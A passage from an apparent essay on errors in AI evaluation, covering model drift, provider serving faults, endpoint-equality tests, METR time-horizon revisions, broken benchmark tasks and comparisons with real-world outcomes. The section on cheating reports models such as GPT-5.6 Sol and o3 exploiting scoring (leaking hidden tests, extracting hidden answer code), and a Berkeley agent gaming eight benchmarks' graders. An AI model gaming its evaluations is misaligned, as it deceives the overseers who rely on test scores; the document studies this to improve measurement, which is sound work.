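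The 84.0% comes from the later version of the study, which included composites. A default guess cannot explain it, because even if the March version got every prime right, it must have recognised at least 68% of the composites. But the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed all numbers with a factor below 30, which excluded about 95% of the composites in the range. The March version could apparently spot easy cases, such as even numbers, but not hard ones. The June version might have managed the easy cases too if a prompt had got it to write out the steps, but neither team reports finding one.

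The programming test separates behaviour from ability more clearly. Chen and colleagues submitted the models' answers to 50 easy problems, unedited, to an automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The 10% score understates the June version's ability by 60 points, but it is the right figure for a company whose software runs the raw output. With only 50 problems, chance could just about explain the rise to 70%, but not the fall to 10%.

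Safety results also went out of date between the two versions. The share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. With a popular jailbreak prompt added to the questions, the share fell from 78% to 31%.

Those versions had separate names, so a careful user could tell them apart. A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Kirgis and others, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

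### The same model from different providers

Several companies often serve the same open model, so their versions can be compared directly. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model. Besides the rate limits and cut-off answers mentioned earlier, Epoch AI saw some requests time out after ten minutes and a few answers repeat until they reached the token limit.

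Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a share $f$ of requests fails every attempt and the model gets a share $p$ of the rest right, the score is $p(1-f)$. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 76% if 5% of requests fail this way. The lower figure is appropriate for a claim about the provider's service, since its customers run into the same failures, but it is too low for a claim about the model. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before publishing benchmark results.

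Providers served GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New releases often have bugs that take time to fix, while evaluators want to publish results as soon as possible. Testing through outside providers can therefore make a new model look worse than it is compared with an older one. Five models are too few to show how large this bias usually is, but Epoch AI says other releases have followed the same pattern.

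The interface through which software calls a model can also affect its scores. The 23-point gap mentioned earlier comes from MiniMax (2025), which tested its model M2 on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench. M2 scored 87 with its reasoning from previous turns in context and 64 without it. The widely used Chat Completions interface did not pass that reasoning back to the model, so many users got the weaker performance without knowing it. On other benchmarks the gap ranged from 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified to 12.6 on BrowseComp, a web-search test. These are the developer's own figures, from a post that recommends its platform, but the cause is plausible. OpenAI found a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3, where the official harness discarded its model's reasoning.

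### Faults that developers have reported

Serving faults can also affect a developer's own platform. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in August and September that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler and sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

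The first bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% of them in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's platform and below 0.0004% on Google's, so an evaluator who used either would hardly have noticed the bug.

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at finding faults like this because they average over all requests, including the many that were unaffected. If the wrong servers lowered the success rate by 20 points, the measured score would fall by 0.16 points at the August 5 level and by 3.2 points during the worst hour. The standard error on 500 tasks is about two points. Some users were affected far more than average because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

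Over six weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code that led users to complain about quality. The model weights and the API (the interface that other software uses to call the model) were unaffected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

| Change to Claude Code | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
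| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 | April 10 |
| System prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words | April 16 | April 20 |

An evaluator who tested the same models through the API would have seen no change. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's internal tests had shown medium effort to be only slightly worse on most tasks. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task without a break would never trigger it.

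### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An *endpoint* is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. Comparing benchmark scores is a crude way to check whether two endpoints serve the same model, since different models can have the same score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. One set of answers comes from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model, and the other from the endpoint under test. The procedure is as follows:

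1. Choose about 25 prompts. In the main experiments, these were short passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from both sources, with the same settings and enough randomness for the answers to vary.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token or character. This count is the similarity $k$.
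4. Compare the average similarity within each source with the average similarity between them.
5. Mix the answers, divide them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation many times. If the real difference is larger than in 99% of the random divisions, conclude that the endpoints differ.

With $y$ and $y'$ for two answers from the reference and $z$ and $z'$ for two from the endpoint, the fourth step calculates

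$$D=\mathrm{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathrm{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathrm{E}[k(y,z)].$$

Suppose each answer is either "yes" or "no", and the reference outputs "yes" 80% of the time and the endpoint 60%. Two reference answers agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer with probability 0.56. This gives $D=0.68+0.52-1.12=0.08$. If both output "yes" equally often, $D$ would be zero.

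In simulations, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, fewer than one false alarm would be expected. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its endpoints passed. The team disclosed this interest and says it did not share the results with any provider before publication.

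The test shows that two endpoints differ but not whether one is worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some providers' versions of Llama differed from the published weights as much as a different model would.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that two endpoints are the same. At 77.4% power, nearly a quarter of altered models would pass. The test detected a swap between two Llama models only about three-quarters of the time, and it was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on smaller changes, including removing some of a model's weights, which it detected reliably only when half the weights were gone.

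Even a very sensitive test covers only the prompts it uses. A new safeguard that blocks chemistry questions may not change how the model continues Wikipedia articles. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore applies the same kind of statistic to the tools an agent chooses. A closed model has no published weights to use as the reference, so an outsider can only compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change but not whether the original model was what the provider claimed.

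### How often served models change

Regular monitoring requires a cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

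The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, although not all of them for the whole period. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are public. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

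No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply. The rate could be too low because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. It also counts changes that may not matter to users, such as one that was probably a superficial change in how the software displayed tokens.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, return these probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, which doesn't need them, searches for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, even a tiny change in the model can then change which token is chosen, and so visibly change the answer. They tried the method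 on 131 endpoints and found such prompts easily for most of them.

### How results age

A score describes the system on the day of the test. Suppose a developer or provider changes the system $\lambda$ times a year on average, and each change moves the true value by an amount with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If the result had bias $b$ and random variance $\sigma^2$ when it was new, and the changes are independent, its mean squared error after $t$ years is

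$$\text{MSE}(t)=(b-\lambda\mu t)^2+\sigma^2+\lambda t(\mu^2+\tau^2).$$

If the changes have no usual direction, $\mu$ is zero and only the last term grows with time. The table uses the observed rate of 0.86 changes a year, a typical initial error of three points, and four points per change. The four points are a guess because the monitoring study measured how often models change, not how much their scores move.

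| Age of result | Chance that the model has changed | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0% | 3.0 |
| 3 months | 19% | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 35% | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 58% | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 82% | 6.0 |

After a year, 42% of results are still as accurate as when they were new, because the model has not changed, and most of the others are less accurate than the table's average. If each change also improved the model by two points on average, the average year-old result would be a further 1.7 points too low.

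The formula assumes that changes are permanent. Temporary faults, such as Anthropic's bugs, do not accumulate, but a score measured during one stays misleading after the developer fixes the fault. A score for a downloaded copy of an open model does not go out of date in this way, as long as the claim is about that copy and not a provider's service.

### Re-testing a fixed set of tasks

An evaluator can correct for some of this drift by running a small set of tasks alongside the original test and repeating those tasks later with the same settings. If accuracy on them changes by $d$, the original score $s$ is updated to $s+d$. The correction's precision depends on how many answers change between right and wrong. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March 2023 to 82.4% in June, and 12.2% of its answers changed. With 100 questions like these, the standard error of $d$ would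 be as much as 3.5 points, so the evaluator could easily miss a drop of 4.2 points. Reducing the standard error to one point could take about 1,200 questions.

When the correction is this noisy, applying only part of it works better. In the one-year example above, drift contributes a typical error of 3.7 points. The best share of $d$ to apply is the variance of the drift divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error, or about half in this example. Applying that share reduces the error from drift to about 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 if all of $d$ is applied.

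The evaluator should also compare individual answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same exam fell by only 0.8 points, although 27.9% of its answers changed. Some answers change even when the same version runs twice, so the evaluator needs a baseline. When Chen and colleagues repeated opinion questions with the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

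Re-testing does not remove bias already in the original result, such as bias from a faulty answer key. The small set also has to resemble the full test, since a change that affects only long tasks will not appear in a set of short ones. Contamination may raise a later model's score on the fixed tasks.

Repeating the same prompt cannot separate a change in behaviour from a loss of ability. A re-test of GPT-4 in June 2023 would have recorded a fall from 52% to 10% on programming problems. The evaluator would have seen the improvement only by keeping the raw answers and grading them again without the formatting marks. A practical compromise is to check the endpoint often with a cheap one-token test and, when that test detects a change, run a larger set of tasks with more than one prompt. This will still miss changes to a product such as Claude Code that leave the API unchanged, so a claim about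 the product requires re-testing the product.

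## Audits, repeat runs and re-analyses of published results

Re-testing a model months later shows how much the system has changed. Testing the same version twice, or analysing the same data differently, shows how much a result depends on the evaluator. METR's time horizon is the most useful case because METR has published its corrections one at a time, usually with both the old and new values.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

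METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Version 1.1 of its test suite has 228 tasks from about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

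$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\cdot4^{-1/\beta}$.

In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, meaning that the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A scoring fault that lowered a 50% success rate to 45%, and shifted the log-odds equally at all task lengths, would shorten the 50% horizon by about 29%.

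METR calculates a 95% interval by drawing random samples of the task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. The interval covers chance variation in which tasks the suite contains and how the runs turn out, but leaves out uncertainty in the human times, the shape of the curve and the scoring rules.

Chance in which tasks are included affects results more than chance variation between runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the tasks in the first two groups would add little information.

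### The published revisions

| Reason for the difference | Model | 50% time horizon | Size of the difference | Comparison with a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks and test software | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min, then 5 h 20 min | +11% | Inside the old interval (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) |
| New tasks and test software | GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min, then 3 h 34 min | +55% | Inside the old interval (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) |
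| New tasks and test software | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min, then 3.6 min | −57% | Outside the old interval (4.0 to 16.1 min) |
| Corrected curve fitting | Recent models | Various | Up to −20% | Small beside a typical interval, often a factor of two each way |
| Reward hacking excluded | GPT-5.4 | About 13 h, then about 6 h | −54% | Slightly more than a factor of two |
| Three ways of scoring cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | More than 23-fold | The two higher values lie outside the interval for the lowest (5 to 40 h) |

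The first three rows come from January 2026, when METR moved from version 1.0 of its suite to version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the others. METR lists old and new values for seven models, and six of the new values fall within the old intervals. Because 155 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 came from the old suite, the old and new estimates should have been closer together than if all the tasks were new. With entirely new tasks, one value in seven outside its old interval would be unremarkable, because the new estimates have sampling error too.

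METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the update also slightly changed the quantity it measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, suggests another reason for GPT-4's large fall. Difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. In that range, a small change in measured ability can produce a large change in the horizon. The result also means that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An error by a factor of two is therefore more serious at 5 hours than at 5 minutes.

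The March correction fixed a mistake in the fitting program, which had penalised large values of $\beta$ and so made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models succeed at most of the suite, so their curves fall to 50% only near the longest tasks, and flattening those curves lengthened the estimated horizon. The mistake tended to shorten the horizon for weak models, so it made progress between generations look a little faster than the data supported.

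The fit is also sensitive to tasks far from the horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

### Corrections in combination

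METR tried many other reasonable choices on the same data, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Three had large effects on Opus 4.6:

- *Private tasks only.* About 15% of the tasks are public, so METR repeated the analysis without them.
- *A common slope.* METR fitted one value of $\beta$ to all models instead of a separate one for each. This version was the best at predicting results on task families that METR had left out of the fit.
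- *A correction for noisy human times.* METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When no person has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. METR added extra noise in simulations, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no noise.

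METR's results for the combinations form a small crossed design. Two of the values below are approximate because they come from METR's percentages.

| Private tasks only | Common slope | Noise correction | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 11 h 59 min | |
| Yes | No | No | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| No | Yes | No | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| No | No | Yes | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
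| Yes | Yes | No | about 5 h 45 min | −52% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 h 20 min | −55% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7 h 51 min | −34% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 h 36 min | −53% |

If the three effects multiplied independently, they would reduce the horizon to 3 hours 11 minutes. The actual figure is 5 hours 36 minutes because the corrections overlap. The common slope and the noise correction both steepen the curve for Opus 4.6, so once either is applied, the other has little further effect. An evaluator who measured each correction separately and then multiplied them would overcorrect.

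METR concludes that reasonable modelling choices generally keep the estimates within its published intervals, and that the selection of tasks remains the main source of uncertainty. But an interval that accounts for the selection of tasks does not also cover other errors. Suppose the interval is a factor of two each way, and the modelling choices add an independent uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 that is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. The combined interval is then only slightly wider, at a factor of 2.2 each way. If the choices instead lower the estimate by 30%, an interval of 6–24 hours should shift to about 4–17 hours.

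Errors in the human times can also bias the horizons downward. METR averages only the successful human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the data with failed attempts included, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. That is about enough to offset METR's noise correction, though the table above shows why multiplying separate corrections is unsafe. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

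The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. But switching to METR's new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that cannot be ruled out from the published data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they did.

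Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate beyond the data, but it is harder to find people to complete them under timed conditions.

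### When a model cheats

The largest disagreements in the revisions come from scoring, and the published intervals do not cover them. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its ReAct harness. On one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

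METR usually counts runs with cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Dropping those runs gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Each of the two intervals excludes the other method's estimate. Neither accounts for the possibility that the scoring rule is wrong, so a reader who saw only one would underestimate the uncertainty.

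Suppose a model honestly solves 45% of tasks of a certain length, cheats on 10% and fails the other 45%. Without cheating, it might have solved none or all of the tasks it cheated on, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, a range called the identified set. Dropping the cheating runs gives 50%, which assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others. On a curve as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, the horizon is about twice as long at the top of this range as at the bottom.

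The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is far wider because the cheating affected several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Dropping the runs with cheating leaves no data for those tasks. Counting these runs as successes makes the tasks look solved, so the curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to decide, but the time-horizon test contributed little to the decision.

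More runs would not show which rule is right, but METR could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, which would show whether the model can solve them honestly. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same tasks could see the same model cheat at different rates.

Imperfect detection of cheating adds further error. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them. Any cheating this process misses still counts as success. Some honest solutions may also look like exploits, and rejecting those would make the estimated time horizon too short.

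### Broken tasks and contamination

Flawed tasks are common even in prominent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. If every other problem were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, but the true share is probably higher because the audit did not examine the remaining 362.

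OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, intended as a harder successor, are broken. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

An impossible task lowers a strong model's score more than a weak model's, because the weak model would probably have failed it anyway. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a model that can solve 80% of sound tasks scores 56%, and one that can solve 20% scores 14%. These are losses of 24 and 6 points, so the gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 42.

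Contamination raises scores and can interact with broken tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Suppose a test accepts only a function name that the instructions never mention. A model will almost certainly fail, however well it programs, unless it has memorized the published solution. If 82 of the 500 problems are broken in this way, a model that solves 80% of the sound problems and has memorized no solutions scores 67%. An equally capable model that has memorized the solutions to half of the broken problems scores 75%. The eight-point lead comes entirely from memorization, and both scores are still below the 80% that the models achieve on sound problems.

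Contamination is hard to confirm from scores alone. When METR dropped its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, while most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning research tasks, some of which Opus 4.6 solved every time and its predecessor rarely or never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

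A benchmark with few tasks is also easier to influence without copying any answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the best models in 2025. Changing the result on one task moves the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to.

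OpenAI recommends checking for contamination by testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep questions or answers private. Both measures help, but neither can rule out that a model was trained on close variants.

Evaluators might hope that broken tasks and false successes roughly cancel. Whether they do depends on the score itself. Suppose that 15% of recorded failures should have been passes, about the share that Dong and colleagues found for computer-use agents, and that 5% of recorded passes should have been failures. If the recorded score is $s$, the corrected score is

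$$0.95s+0.15(1-s).$$

A model that scores 30% should have scored 39%, while one that scores 90% should have scored 87%. The errors cancel at 75%. If the error rates are the same throughout, the benchmark scores weak models too low and strong models too high, so it would exaggerate progress from one generation to the next.

Dong and colleagues checked only recorded failures, while a team at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for false successes. According to Buntz, the team built an agent to exploit the scoring software of eight agent benchmarks, and it scored about 100% on six of them without solving any task. This shows how high a false score could go, but not how often ordinary models take such shortcuts. That rate varies greatly, and METR found in 2025 that models such as o3 cheated in up to 100% of runs on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. A fair estimate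 of the net error therefore needs a random sample of both passes and failures from the model under test.

### Repeat runs by different teams

Laboratories that measure physical quantities often check their uncertainty by measuring the same object separately and comparing the results. AI evaluators can do the same with a model. Suppose that team $i$ reports

$$x_i=\theta+B+b_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $B$ is a bias that all the teams share, $b_i$ is the team's own bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is the random error that it states. If the stated errors have variance $u^2$ and the results vary between teams with variance $S^2$, then $S^2-u^2$ estimates the variance of the teams' own biases.

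For example, five teams might report scores of 49, 52, 55, 58 and 61, each with a stated standard error of two points. The standard deviation between them is 4.7 points, which leaves $\sqrt{4.7^2-2^2}=4.3$ points of error that no team listed. A realistic 95% interval for one team's score would be about ±9 points instead of ±4. The teams would have to exchange prompts, harnesses or judges to find out what caused the extra scatter.

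Epoch AI made a comparison of this kind when it checked published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight models against its own runs:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
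| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant by Epoch AI's test, but the test is weak at detecting small exaggerations. A developer's score would have to be about four to six points too high to stand out. This is because the standard errors include luck in which questions the benchmark contains. Both sides used the same questions, so this luck affects both scores and cannot explain a difference between them.

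Looking at the models together is more informative. Seven of the published scores come from the developers, while Mistral's comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Six of the seven developer scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. With so few models, this could be chance, but it could also be because developers know better prompts for their own models or pick their better runs. Testing each model separately would miss a consistent difference of this size.

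When METR moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes and 78. These differences are well within the 95% intervals, but the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both runs. METR therefore compared each model's results task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. On the new task suite, o3's horizon was almost the same with both, at 116 and 119 minutes, so the effect of the software seems to depend on the tasks as well as the model.

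Agreement is also less informative when the intervals are wide. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the model's performance when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. AISI had found 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks. Agreement across different tasks is some evidence for the estimate, but any AISI result between 8 minutes and an hour would also have agreed.

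National institutes in the International Network have also begun to hold joint exercises in which several of them test the same model. If they all use one protocol, differences in their scores reflect mistakes in following it, differences in software, and randomness. If each institute chooses its own prompts, harness and judge, the spread in scores also shows how much those choices matter. A shared protocol is better for comparing models, but it hides the error that those choices introduce.

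Comparisons between teams, like crossed designs, miss any error that every result shares, which is $B$ in the formula above. Epoch AI acknowledges that its check of GPQA-Diamond would not detect biases in its own method. To find shared errors, someone has to examine what the teams have in common, such as the test items and the scoring. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by auditing its problems.

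## Comparing test results with behaviour outside the test

Teams that share a wrong answer key can agree perfectly and all be wrong, but events outside the test do not depend on the answer key. If a test predicts the value $f$ for something whose true value is $\theta$, and an evaluator later measures it as $o$, then

$$f-o=(f-\theta)-(o-\theta).$$

The first bracket is the test's total error, and the second is the error in measuring the outcome. When the outcome measurement is good, the gap $f-o$ is close to the total error, including any part due to causes that nobody listed. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in this total. A test that loses ten points to a weak harness and gains ten from contamination will match the outcome exactly until someone improves the harness.

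The method also needs an observable outcome, so it can't be applied to most claims about the best a model can do, though it can be applied to claims about how the model behaves in use or how much it helps people.

### Code that passes the tests and code that projects accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch (a proposed change to a program) as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, maintainers decide which patches to accept. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted 68%.

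Maintainers reject some good patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The corrected rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores (with a standard error of 2.7 points), compared with 35 points below without the correction. These gaps imply that the models scored about 58% on average and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their patches, or 33% after the correction.

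The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 patches. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to 16 points if the true rate were 55% and widen to 30 if it were 81%.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. When it checked 31 such patches, it found wrongly rejected ones for only one of 27 problems, but a sample this small is compatible with a rate of up to 19%. If maintainers would accept 15% of the failed patches, the gap would fall from 24 points to about 15. The gap is therefore the net effect of false passes and false failures, which partly offset each other.

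Maintainers rejected patches for poor style, for breaking other code and for not solving the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The benchmark score is therefore about 24 points too high as a measure of how often a model's patch is ready to accept unchanged. The study does not show that the score is too high as a measure of what the models could achieve with a reviewer's help.

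### Trials of AI assistance

METR could subtract an acceptance rate from a benchmark score because both are percentages of the same set of problems. It is harder to convert a score into the time a programmer saves. Someone has to forecast the time saved from the score, and the gap between the forecast and the actual saving then includes the forecaster's error as well as the test's.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Experts in machine learning predicted that AI would shorten the work by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and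 after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%.

At that time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. But the projects in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average, so they may have needed less help than most programmers. The result is strong evidence against the forecasts for this group and much weaker evidence about other programmers.

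In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took part again:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back certain tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse. The trial therefore missed much of the work in which AI saves the most time. Suppose that tasks in the trial take 4% less time with AI, while the tasks that developers hold back make up a third of their work and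 take 50% less. The true saving is then 19%, but even a larger trial with the same problem would still give a figure of 4%.

Asking people avoids this problem, but they can misjudge how much AI tools help them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew that the developers in the first trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect.

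### The trial with laboratory novices

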